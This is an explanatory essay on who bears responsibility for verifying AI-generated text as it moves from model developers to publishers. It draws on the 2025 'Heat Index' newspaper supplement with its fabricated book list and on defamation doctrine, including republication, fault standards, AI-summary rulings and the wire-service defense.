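# Who must verify AI output as it passes from model developers to publishers

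## How AI text passes from a model to a reader

A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of text. Its output can contain unsourced false statements written as fluently as the true ones, so someone has to compare it with evidence before readers rely on it. It is hard to settle who should do this because the text often passes through several parties. One company trains the model, another may build a product on it, somebody uses the product to write an article, and syndicators, publishers and websites distribute the article. Defamation law, negligence law, contracts and newer statutes on AI give some of these parties reasons to check, but judges and legislators developed most of those rules for text that a person had first drafted.

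### The "Heat Index" supplement

In May 2025 two American newspapers printed a summer guide, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", that recommended nonexistent books. The guide came from King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst. King Features is a syndicator, which means it sells the same finished content, mostly comics, puzzles and advice columns, to many publishers. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a 56-page version on Thursday, May 15, according to its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content*. The Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page version the following Sunday.

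One article listed 15 books for the summer, but only five of them exist, according to The Public's Radio's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The article attributed the other ten to real novelists. It credited Isabel Allende with "Tidewater Dreams", a climate novel, and Percival Everett with "The Rainmakers", about artificial rain in a near-future American West. The first real book was number eleven on the list, Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* noted.

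Other pages had the same problem. An article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as a coordinator at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel (2025) wrote to Ellison for *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* and report that he runs a forest-therapy company in the region, has never worked for the park service and had never communicated with the article's author. Another article quoted Catherine Furst as a food anthropologist at Cornell University, but a Cornell spokesperson told them that no such person worked there. The hammock article also cited a 2023 paper by Jennifer Campos, whom it identified as a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado. A search of the journal found nothing by her, according to a news report that Miller (2025) reproduced in *Sun-Times in AI flap*. The only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a former student who works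 in advertising.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, wrote much of the section. He described the work to The Washington Post, whose story appears in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. He began in February for a March deadline, without a particular city in mind or knowing which papers would run the section. For the book list, he considered looking at Goodreads, a book-review site, or calling local bookstores, but asked a chatbot instead. He did not check its answer, and was later unsure whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude.

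He sent King Features his first draft, which the company apparently accepted without substantive changes. The Sun-Times circulation department bought the section to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The department put the Sun-Times name on the cover and sent the section to subscribers. On the evening of Monday, May 19, four days after the Inquirer's readers got the guide, a book blogger posted a photograph of the list and pointed out the fake titles.

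### Who each party thought should have checked

Buscaglia took all of the blame. *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake, AI-Created...* (Mariotti, 2025) quotes his interview with the Sun-Times, in which he said, "I just kind of republished this list." He told NPR that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate" and that he had betrayed that trust. On this view, the writer is responsible for checking the text, and everyone who handles it afterward may rely on that check.

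In a statement that PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* prints at length, King Features cited its strict policy against creating content with AI and faulted the writer for not disclosing that he had used it. The company did not explain what its own editors had done with the draft. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the material, and the company's chief executive declined to comment to Ragan.

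The Sun-Times first stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. Victor Lim, an executive at Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the paper, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the company had reviewed the section and that it had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features. Because the supplier was a newspaper publisher, he said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this." Melissa Bell, the chief executive, published a long apology nine days after the story broke. She counted five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes the apology, in which she wrote that AI had played a part but "at every step in the process, people made choices to allow this to happen."

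The Inquirer's position was similar to the Sun-Times' first one. Its newsroom had no part in the supplement, and the use of AI breached the paper's policies, but the Inquirer's name was on the cover.

Outside observers disagreed about how much responsibility the papers bore. The media commentator Dan Kennedy did not really blame their editors, since the insert came from a respected media organization. He argued in *AI roundup* that King Features should have edited it thoroughly before sending it out. Mark Jacob, a former editor at the Chicago Tribune, told Axios that news outlets should carefully review anything that goes out under their brand. Kennedy's view resembles the wire-service defense in American law, under which a publisher is ordinarily not at fault for repeating a reputable news agency's story that it had no reason to doubt. His view has some merit, because a paper that rechecks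 every line of a purchased supplement loses much of the saving that made the purchase attractive. But the papers could have found the problem with a single search for the first title on the list.

The parties also made different changes. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition, removed the section from its electronic version and promised that licensed content would meet the same editorial standards as its own. Under its later policy, licensed content must be clearly labeled with its source, must not look like the newsroom's work, and must go through a new Standards team that works with newsroom editors. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, said the paper was looking at ways to vet such supplements better. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia but did not promise in its statement to edit differently.

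King Features and the Inquirer both treated the episode mainly as a breach of a rule against AI. Such a rule governs how writers work, and it depends on them to be honest about their methods. It would not catch a mistake a writer made without AI, such as misremembering a title. Bought-in content also carried risks before chatbots. According to Axios, the Sun-Times and the Tribune both stopped using a supplier called Journatic in 2012 after accusations of fake bylines and plagiarism.

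### The links of the chain

The full distribution chain for a generated text has seven links, though many texts skip some of them. "Heat Index" passed through most of the seven. The table lists what each party normally sees and what it could realistically check.

| Link | In the "Heat Index" case | What it can see | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the model and offers it to others | OpenAI or Anthropic | The model's errors in testing, but seldom the purpose of a given answer | The model's general accuracy, and single answers only by automated means |
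| Integrator: builds a product on a model | The same company as the developer | The product's built-in instructions and any documents or search results it supplies to the model | Whether answers in the product's own field match those documents |
| User: asks for the text | Marco Buscaglia | The request, the raw answer and what happened to it afterwards | Every statement, before anyone else relies on it |
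| Syndicator | King Features | The draft and its writer, but the use of AI only if the writer discloses it | Any public fact, and the writer's sources on request |
| Publisher | Sun-Times and Inquirer | Finished pages and the supplier's name | Any public fact, and the supplier's procedures on request |
| Platform: hosts or distributes what others post | Social networks, which carried photographs of the list | A post and the account behind it, among a vast number of others | A small share of posts, often after a complaint |
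| Reader | Subscribers | The page and the name on its cover | Any public fact, in the reader's own time |

The developer and the integrator were the same company here because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell chat products that run on their own models. They are different companies when, for example, a software firm rents a model and builds a headline-writing tool for newspapers on it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes integrators as the firms that put models into applications and so shape how people use them. Some legal scholars call the integrator a "deployer", but the EU's AI Act uses that word for an organization that uses an AI system in its own work.

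In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine what each party early in the chain knows. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use the models. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm will occur, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing about the failures the developer found in testing. Commercial confidentiality prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one party has a complete picture of the system.

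Wang and colleagues also argue that a company that builds a screening tool for employers can anticipate how the tool might do harm, while a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. The problem gets worse when a second firm trains the model further on its own material or builds it into a larger product, because nobody can then cleanly separate what each firm contributed.

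Both papers are mainly about the risks of AI systems in general, and they discuss knowledge of how a system behaves. Checking a finished sentence mostly requires knowledge of the world, which parties further along the chain do not lose in the same way. King Features could not see Buscaglia's conversation with the chatbot, and the newspapers knew even less about how he had worked, but any of them could have looked up "Tidewater Dreams" in a library catalogue. The reporters who investigated the supplement wrote to Ellison and called Cornell without access to the model or the writer's files. Readers had even less to work with and still found the fake titles.

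The exception is a statement that rests on something private, such as an interview. If a writer quotes a conversation that nobody recorded, an editor can ask for notes or contact the person quoted, but a reader usually can't do either. For example, anyone who emailed Ellison could easily learn that he hadn't made the remarks attributed to him, but this was quite hard to establish otherwise.

Reed and colleagues see little regulatory difficulty when an AI system only presents information, because a person then decides what to do with it. They add that this person may come to approve the output without exercising any judgment, which fairly describes how the first person in the chain handled the reading list.

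### What counts as verification

Verification means checking a statement against evidence to find out whether it is true. Verifying that Allende wrote "Tidewater Dreams" means looking for the book in her publisher's list, a catalogue or a shop. Finding the entry plausible is not verification, because language models produce plausible prose whether or not the facts are right.

Editing does not verify a text either, though the same people often do both. An editor can repeatedly improve the wording around a quotation without checking its source. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not stand up to scrutiny.

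Three other practices affect AI text without testing its truth. Labeling tells readers that software or an outside supplier produced a text. Provenance is the record of where a text came from and who has handled it. Content moderation is a platform's decision to keep, demote or remove a post under its own rules, many of which, such as those on spam or nudity, don't concern accuracy. With "King Features" on the cover, subscribers would have known whose work they were reading, and a full record of the list's origin would have given an editor good reason to check it more closely. But neither measure alone would have removed "Tidewater Dreams" from the page, and a tool that detected AI writing would have flagged the five genuine recommendations along with the ten false ones.

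The Sun-Times' later policy mixes these practices. Its first two requirements, stating the source and not passing the content off as the newsroom's, are labeling. The third, review by the Standards team, may amount to verification, depending on whether the team looks up the facts or only reads the pages.

Verification can also be inconclusive. The supplement quoted a remark about hammocks that Brianna Madia, the author of a book about living in a van, supposedly made to Outside magazine in 2023. Nobody could find the remark online. She did not appear in the magazine's online stories from that year, and her interviews there in 2017 and 2019 did not mention hammocks. This does not quite prove that she never said it, but a careful editor would still cut the quotation.

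### Three kinds of error

False statements in AI text arise in different ways, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is a false statement that a model produces without a source. "Tidewater Dreams" is an example, and the professors Furst and Campos appear to be others. Wang and colleagues observe that general-purpose models regularly produce invented names, fake quotations and nonexistent sources. A checker finds a fabrication by searching for its source and finding none.

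A model may also accurately repeat an error in its source. In June 2025, for example, a chatbot with web search could have found a copy of the Sun-Times list and recommended "Tidewater Dreams", correctly citing the newspaper. Anyone who checked the citation would have found the title there, and only a second, independent source would have shown the error. The newspapers likewise reproduced accurately what their supplier had sent them, so a title fabricated at the start of the chain was faithfully repeated further along it.

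In other cases the source is accurate but the summary misstates it. Ellison had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, and he suggested that this might be why his name had come up. If he is right, the article drew on an accurate source but got his employer and his words wrong. Comparing the article with its source exposes this kind of error, while only confirming that the source exists does not.

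It can be impossible to tell from a published article whether an AI tool fabricated a quotation or badly summarized a real source. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of press mistakes, *AI in journalism*, for the trade magazine Press Gazette. It includes an article that quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre as saying in a March speech that "turncoats" should resign their seats. Poilievre had not used the word. In an April speech, he had said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The reporter had relied on an AI tool. If the tool was working from the April speech, it summarized the speech badly and the summary ended up in quotation marks. If it had no text of the speech, it fabricated the quotation. The reporter was in the best position to find out, and the published correction said that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

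### Duties, defenses and fault

The law can affect checking through duties and defenses, which are easy to confuse. A duty requires someone to act. If a freelancer's contract requires the freelancer to confirm every fact, skipping that work is a breach even if all the facts turn out to be right. A defense matters only after somebody has sued, and it lets a defendant escape liability. When a court excuses a newspaper because it reasonably relied on a news agency, the court decides that the newspaper need not pay, without deciding that anyone else had to check.

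Most of the law on false statements sets out liability and defenses, and little of it directly requires anyone to verify. A newspaper that checks nothing but happens to print only true statements has not defamed anyone. The threat of damages gives publishers a reason to check, and the strength of that reason depends on what a claimant must prove.

Defamation is the branch of law that protects reputation. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, gives it four elements:

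- a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, meaning one that tends to lower the claimant in the eyes of others;
- publication without a legal privilege to at least one other person, so that a private email can be enough;
- fault on the publisher's part, amounting at least to negligence;
- harm, which the claimant must prove for some statements and which the law presumes for others.

Liability rules differ in how much fault they require. Under strict liability, a publisher is liable for a false and damaging statement even if it took care to avoid errors. English common law took this approach in *Hulton v Jones* (1910), in which a newspaper printed a comic sketch about an invented churchwarden named Artemus Jones and had to compensate a real barrister of that name. The case is relevant to generated text because a name invented by a model will sometimes belong to a living person,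 as happened with Jennifer Campos. English law still starts from strict liability but limits it with defenses.

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. An editor who prints an anonymous accusation of theft against a shopkeeper without trying to confirm it is probably negligent. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers and broadcasters who defame private individuals. Negligence has become the usual minimum degree of fault required.

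Actual malice is harder to prove. It means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is, as when an editor runs a story about a senator after the only witness has admitted inventing it. It has little to do with ill will. American public officials have had to prove it since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and the Supreme Court later extended the requirement to other public figures. Failing to investigate is not enough by itself. The publisher must have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true, and an editor who never looks at a page is unlikely to have any.

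A defamation case over the "Heat Index" book list would probably have failed before any court reached the question of fault. Allende, a public figure, would have had to prove actual malice, but first she would have had to show that a recommendation for a climate novel she did not write had damaged her reputation. Ellison, a private individual, would have had to prove only negligence, but he too would have needed to show how a wrong employer and invented advice about hammocks had damaged his reputation.

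## When repeating a falsehood counts as publishing it

If the hammock article in "Heat Index" had falsely accused Mark Ellison of stealing from the national park, he could have sued the writer, King Features or the newspapers. American law would count all of them as publishers of the accusation, because a person who repeats a defamatory statement also publishes it.

### The republication rule

Under § 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, reproduced in a Yale Law Tech class handout (2021), anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is open to the same liability as its original publisher. Section 581 makes an exception for those who only deliver or transmit someone else's words, such as booksellers. They are liable only if they know or have reason to know that the material is defamatory. A newspaper does not qualify merely because an outsider wrote the text. It can be liable even for defamatory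 letters to the editor and advertisements, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in *Republication in the Internet age*.

Naming the source of a falsehood does not protect the person who repeats it. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh quotes an old maxim for this principle, "Tale bearers are as bad as the tale makers," and gives the example of *Martin v. Wilson Publishing* (1985). A Rhode Island newspaper had reported a rumor that a local developer was guilty of arson, and added that some residents were stretching the facts. The court held that the report could still be defamatory.

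The usual justification for treating repetition as publication is that repeating a falsehood does damage of its own. The repetition reaches people who missed the original, and they may trust the repeater more, as when a newspaper picks up an accusation from an anonymous leaflet. The rule also stops people from spreading a libel at no risk by attributing it to someone else.

English lawyers call their version the repetition rule. Lord Devlin gave the classic statement of it in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), treating hearsay as equivalent to a direct statement. Someone who writes "I have been told that the treasurer is a thief" and pleads truth as a defense must prove that the treasurer is a thief, not just that somebody said so. But when two newspapers in that case reported that the police fraud squad was investigating a company, the House of Lords held that ordinary readers would not take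 news of an inquiry as an accusation of guilt.

In both countries, then, a blogger who puts "according to ChatGPT" in front of a false accusation gains little from the phrase.

### How the fault requirement changed the rule

The republication rule dates from a time when publishers were strictly liable, so someone who repeated a defamatory falsehood could be made to pay damages even if they had every reason to trust the source. *Gertz* changed this in 1974. A repeater still counts as a publisher, but the claimant must now also prove that the repeater was itself at fault for repeating the falsehood.

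Courts judge each party's fault by what that party knew and could have done. A freelancer who copies an accusation from a chatbot without checking it may well be negligent. The newspaper that buys the article may have had good reason to trust the freelancer, which is the idea behind the wire-service defense. Several publishers can therefore repeat a false accusation when only one of them, or none, is liable. In England, where liability is still strict, anyone who repeats the accusation is liable unless they have a defense.

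Under American law, a reporter who repeats a charge against a public figure and calls it dubious may be worse off than one who never considered whether it was true. The Restatement makes a repeater subject to liability even if he expressly states that he does not believe the charge, as another post on The Volokh Conspiracy explains. That statement is also evidence that he had serious doubts about the charge, which would amount to actual malice.

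### Accusations that a reporter may repeat unverified

Two American privileges relax these rules. The fair-report privilege covers accounts of official proceedings, such as trials and legislative hearings, if they are accurate and either complete or fairly abridged. A journalist covering a trial may therefore repeat a witness's accusation without checking whether it is true, but must report the testimony accurately.

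This condition matters to anyone who uses a model to summarize court papers. In the events behind *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Nataly Tedone recounts on the media-law blog Inforrm, ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented summary of a real complaint. The summary falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish it, but if he had, the privilege would not have protected him, because the complaint contained no such allegation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), by contrast, a Delaware Superior Court judge listed 22 allegedly false statements by Google's AI tools about the activist Robby Starbuck. A newspaper can generally report the accusations in that case if it accurately presents them as part of his lawsuit.

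The other privilege, neutral reportage, is more contested. It comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a case about a New York Times report of the society's charge that certain scientists were paid to lie about the pesticide DDT. The federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment protects an accurate and disinterested report of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organization makes against a public figure, whether or not the reporter believes the charges.

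Supporters argue that it can be news that someone made a charge, even if the charge is false. The Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* describes an outlet that prints one political figure's outrageous claim about another, along with a denial and a note that the claim is unverified. Good journalism would favor publication, but § 578 exposes the outlet to a lawsuit. Many courts have followed *Edwards*, but Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the privilege in 2004, and the US Supreme Court has never settled the matter. England's Defamation Act 2013 contains a narrower version. A court assessing a public-interest defense must disregard a publisher's failure to verify if the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant.

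Neutral reportage in its original form would rarely cover AI text. It depends on the standing of the person or organization that made the charge, and a chatbot's fabrication about a private citizen isn't news just because a chatbot produced it. Buell argues in *Start Spreading the News* (2000) that the protection should extend to disreputable sources because their claims also shape public debate. On that view, a newspaper might be protected when it reports on a chatbot's falsehood about a politician that has already spread widely, but not when it presents the falsehood as fact.

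### Answering for someone else's repetition

The original publisher can also be liable when others repeat its statement. Under § 576 of the Restatement, it is liable for harm from a repetition that it authorized, intended, or could reasonably have expected. Under a similar rule in the Virginia Supreme Court's *Watt v. McKelvie* (1978), the original publisher is liable if the repetition was a natural and probable consequence of the original publication, or if the publisher actually or presumptively authorized it.

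In the English case *McManus v Beckham* (2002), Victoria Beckham allegedly told customers in a memorabilia shop that an autograph of her husband's was fake. Newspapers reported the incident, and the Court of Appeal allowed the shop's owners to argue that she should pay for the harm the coverage did.

This is fairly simple for the middle of a distribution chain. When a freelancer files an article with a syndicator, both want newspapers to print it, so both can be liable for the printed copies as well as for their own delivery of the text. Repetition can also restart the time limit for suing. In an earlier case discussed by the Virginia Supreme Court in *Watt*, the plaintiff learned of a defamatory letter only when somebody republished it. The trial judge held that the claim was too late, but the higher court reversed and treated the republication as a possible separate claim.

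### Whether an answer to one user is a publication

These rules assume that someone originally published the statement, which can be disputed when the text comes from an AI. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a local roofer, and the answer includes a fabricated claim that the state revoked the roofer's license for fraud. The homeowner pastes the answer into a neighborhood forum. A local news site then uses a second model to turn the forum's posts into a daily digest, which repeats the claim in different words.

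One recipient is enough for publication in defamation law, which has always covered personal letters, telephone calls and notes in an employee's file. Volokh, whose article *Large Libel Models?* (2023) began much of this debate, makes this point in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*. He is responding to the argument that the original answer is not a publication because it is a private exchange with one user and another user might get a different text. Other claims, such as disclosure of private facts, require publicity to a large group. Volokh argues that even for those claims, a statement that reaches many people one at a time should count, as it does when readers visit a web page on different days. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) also treat publishing as communicating to third parties, and they expect most of the argument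 to be about the defendant's state of mind.

The *Starbuck* ruling gives this view some support. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, but the Delaware Superior Court held that he did not have to name the recipients or show that they believed what they read. At that early stage, it was enough for him to allege that two people had approached him about such statements and that Google's own tool had reported that 2,843,917 users received falsehoods about him. The judge did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

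There are two better objections. The first is that people often discover a false answer by asking a chatbot about themselves, and a statement that only its subject has read is not a publication. If the roofer alone had seen the answer, he would have no claim. The second is that the output is not a statement at all. *AI and Defamation*, an online guide to the subject, calls *Asemic Defamation* (2024), by the law professor Dan Burk, the "most pungent" version of the argument that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. This argument is hard to reconcile with how people use chatbots. The homeowner asked about the roofer to decide whether to hire him, and the answer would probably affect that decision.

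In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. Inforrm notes that this would be hard to prove if the statement reached only one user, who didn't believe it. A case over a private answer is therefore hard to win, though the answer may still count as published.

### Who publishes the answer

If an AI's answer counts as a publication, Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* names four candidates for its publisher: the platform, its data scientists, the user who wrote the prompt and the model itself. The model cannot be sued or made to pay damages, so in practice the dispute is about the company and the user.

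Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* argues tentatively that AI companies may be liable under existing American law when their programs invent allegations, complete with made-up quotations and newspaper articles. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law has never required a defendant to write the words, only to publish them with the necessary fault. It cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The tort is the same whether an error comes from an employee's slip or a badly designed machine. In a reply that Volokh discusses in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, a tort scholar, agreed that AI companies are substantially more exposed to liability than traditional internet platforms, though he thought the prospects in some ways "less grim" than Volokh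 did.

The opposing arguments come mostly from the debate about free speech. Salib, a law professor, contends that AI companies design their systems to produce almost any content rather than to convey a particular message, so the output is no more the company's expression than a child's speech is her parents'. He argues that it isn't the user's expression either, because a person who asks a question does not speak through the answer. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy stress that no human speaker knows what a model will produce, and David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack the intent to communicate. However, Salib reports that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson often treat output as its creators' speech, and that Cass Sunstein treats it as the user's.

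Some scholars ask whether the First Amendment protects AI output from regulation, but that is a separate question from libel, which someone can publish without meaning to express anything. Volokh points out that the Restatement's definition of publication covers a person who carelessly leaves a defamatory note where others will see it. A company that offers a chatbot to the public does more than that, since it intends the answers to reach users even though nobody at the company has read them.

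The company's position is better in England. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a case about internet providers, the High Court required knowing involvement in publishing the relevant words. An AI company could argue that it knew nothing about the sentence on the roofer. But the providers in *Bunt* carried messages written by other people, whom the claimant could sue. With a fabricated answer, there may be no one else to sue. Inforrm describes the identity of the publisher as one of the hardest questions in the area, and English courts have not yet decided it. Wills, who compares English and Canadian libel law, warns that small differences between old precedents could have large consequences when courts apply them to language models.

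The question is more complicated when an integrator rents the model. Suppose the homeowner used a chatbot on a home-repair website. The website's owner is the more obvious publisher because it showed the homeowner the answer, while the developer sent the text only to the website's software. A claimant could argue that the developer published the text through the website, or that the developer expected the website to repeat it to a user. Neither argument has been settled.

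### The user who passes it on

The homeowner's forum post is an easier case because a person chose to show the accusation to the neighbors. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) observes that lawsuits over republished output fit traditional doctrine better than suits against AI companies, although most early cases have targeted the companies.

It is less clear whether the homeowner is the first publisher or a republisher. If AI output is the user's own speech, as Sunstein suggests, the chatbot's answer reached nobody except its speaker, and the forum post was the first publication. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* similarly links publication to whether the platform or the prompting user is the speaker. Treating the user as the speaker makes sense when the user supplies the accusation. Someone who asks for a post calling the roofer a fraud uses the model much like a typewriter. But the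 homeowner asked a neutral question and received an accusation she had not thought of, so it seems more accurate to say that she repeated it. Leading questions, such as a request for a list of the roofer's scandals, fall somewhere in between.

Since republishers and first publishers face the same liability under § 578, the distinction matters mainly for defenses. A republisher can try to show that it reasonably relied on its source, which a first publisher doesn't have, or that it is protected by Section 230, a federal statute on liability for other people's online content.

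Either way, the roofer must prove fault, and the Dallas Bar Association notes that courts have not decided what counts as negligence or actual malice in this setting. Developers' warnings probably hurt the homeowner. The law firm Benesch expects courts to continue finding that users knew or should have known that a chatbot's answers could be wrong. That finding would help the developer, but it would also make it harder for the homeowner to argue that she reasonably trusted the answer.

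### Whether the developer answers for pasted text

The roofer might also seek damages from the developer for the harm done by the forum post, arguing under § 576 that the developer should have expected the post. Companies sell chatbots as writing tools, and users routinely copy the results into emails, articles and posts. A developer can expect a customer who asks for a press release to send it out. The roofer's claim might also meet Virginia's test, because a company that permits users to publish output has arguably authorized them to do so.

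The developer can reasonably reply that permission to use a tool's output is not permission to defame people with it, and that its warnings to check the facts suggest it expected users to check before publishing. Volokh's work on disclaimers limits this reply. In his example on The Volokh Conspiracy, a person who writes "I may be misremembering" before accusing a woman of embezzlement can still be liable for libel. A developer that knows many users ignore its warnings can also still expect them to paste unchecked answers.

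Foreseeability therefore looks easier for the roofer to prove than the developer's fault for the original answer. Section 576 extends a publisher's responsibility for a wrongful publication to the harm that follows from it, but it doesn't make an otherwise lawful publication wrongful. If the developer was not at fault when the chatbot answered the homeowner, it does not become liable because she predictably pasted the answer. If it was at fault, the roofer's claim could also cover harm from the whole neighborhood reading her post.

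### Whether a second model repeats or restates

Rewording the accusation in the news site's digest does not by itself make it a new statement, because the republication rule concerns the substance of a charge. A digest that changes "the state revoked his license for fraud" to "officials barred him after finding fraud" repeats the forum post. If the post mentioned only that the roofer's license had expired and the second model added the fraud, the fraud accusation is a new statement.

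In May 2026, a regional court in Munich faced something like this second case in LG München I (2026), which concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When users searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summaries linked the publisher and one of its imprints to dubious business practices. The first source cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they answered the query with a "yes", organized the material in their own way and made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages.

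The court also thought that requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would leave a gap in protection. The people harmed could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation, and Google would have no duty to act on a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. The judges added that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The ruling is an injunction under German law and did not require proof of fault, and Google plans to appeal, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

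Days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same kind of summary. In LG Berlin II (2026), a claimant enforcing the trademarks of several perfumes objected to Google's AI search features. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. The firm considers this closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries, and warns that the Munich court's approach could encourage companies to remove too much.

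The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, while the Munich judges relied heavily on the false connection being missing from the sources. It would be consistent to treat a summary as a repetition when the charge is in the source and as a new statement when the model has added it. If the homeowner made the charge, the roofer could bring a claim against both the homeowner and the news site. The roofer could claim only against the news site, and perhaps the supplier of its model, if the model added the charge.

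A falsehood can be hard to stop even when a model repeats its source accurately. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) includes a case study under English law in which a website publishes a libel that ChatGPT then repeats. The website is plainly liable if the libel originated there. But an injunction or damages against the website would not prevent ChatGPT from repeating the libel to other users, so the victim would need a separate remedy against the company that runs the model.

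## The wire-service defense: relying on a supplier without checking

The wire-service defense, which began as an exception to the strict republication rule, lets publishers rely on some suppliers without checking their work. People who pass on AI text may hope it covers them too.

### The mass suits over telegraph news

In June 1890 the New York Evening Sun printed a news agency's dispatch from Toronto suggesting that Juliette Smith, a merchant's wife, had eloped to New York with a bachelor named Edward Rutherford. In fact Rutherford was a family friend. Smith's husband had arranged for him to accompany her on the train and met them at the station. The Sun did not try to check the story and never retracted it. A jury awarded Smith $7,500, and the Circuit Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the award in *Smith v. Sun Printing & Pub. Ass'n* (1893). The jury could consider the agency's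 good reputation when deciding whether to add punitive damages, but that reputation did not excuse the Sun from paying for the harm.

Smith and Rutherford sued several other papers, and later claimants sued many more. A dispatch of 1892 falsely accused Tyndale Palmer, a businessman, of cheating his employer over the sale of a patent in Brazil, and he sued hundreds of newspapers. In 1903 the agencies reported that the sharpshooter Annie Oakley had stolen a man's trousers to buy cocaine, but the woman who appeared in the Chicago police court was an impostor. Oakley brought 55 suits and collected more than $42,000 from 27 of them in the first three years.

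The newspapers argued that they could not investigate every story that arrived by telegraph. Patrick File (2013), in *‘Bad’ News Travels Fast*, examined 28 appellate decisions from these suits and found that judges rarely accepted the argument. Judge Edward Dunne of Chicago did accept it, and set aside a $15,000 award to Smith, reasoning that no modern newspaper could verify every item and still do the work its readers expected. Juries were sometimes lenient too, and in several of Palmer's cases they found the paper liable but awarded him about six cents.

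Palmer's suit against the New York Daily News anticipated a dispute about AI. The publisher testified that he trusted the United Press, which had sent the story. To show that the agency had misled the paper before, Palmer called a lawyer who had sued the paper in 1890, apparently over the Smith story. The appeals court thought this evidence immaterial because relying on someone else's statement was no defense. The supplier's record became important once courts accepted reliance as a defense.

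### Layne v. Tribune

The leading case for the modern defense is the Supreme Court of Florida's *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933). The Tampa Morning Tribune had printed two dispatches from Washington, one from the Associated Press (AP) and one from Universal Service, about a congressman charged with possessing whiskey during Prohibition. They reported that a grand jury had also indicted the congressman's secretary, and the second dispatch named him as John Layne. No one had indicted Layne, and he sued the Tribune for $15,000.

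Falsely reporting an indictment was ordinarily libelous, and the judges accepted that anyone who repeats a libel is generally liable for it. But they traced that rule to a presumption that someone who repeats an accusation endorses it. Readers of a Tampa newspaper know that its staff did not write a dispatch from Washington, so the judges saw no reason to presume that the paper endorsed it. They compared the paper to a local "screen" that reflects other people's reports.

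They also reasoned that no newspaper could guarantee every item from the established agencies, or check each one in advance, and still publish promptly. The court therefore required a claimant like Layne to show that the paper had reprinted the dispatch recklessly or carelessly, unless he could prove specific damage. Newspapers still owed a high degree of care in the articles they wrote themselves.

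Other courts were divided at first but came to agree, according to Dickinson's *Section 230* (2025). They extended the defense to radio and television, began to call it "conduit liability", and sometimes applied it even to companies that exercised some editorial control over what they carried.

*Layne* created an exception to strict liability. Since *Gertz*, that exception has worked mainly as a rule about what counts as reasonable care. A publisher that doesn't qualify for it can still win, but can't count on ending the case early.

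### The usual elements

The Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, a guide for online publishers, lists four conditions that generally apply in the states that recognize the defense:

- the publisher took the item from a reputable news agency;
- it did not know that the item was false;
- nothing on the face of the item gave reason to doubt it;
- the publisher did not substantially alter it.

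Not every state accepts the defense in this form. New York instead uses a qualified privilege that is also available outside the media. For example, a public relations firm can invoke it after relying on a client for the facts in a press release.

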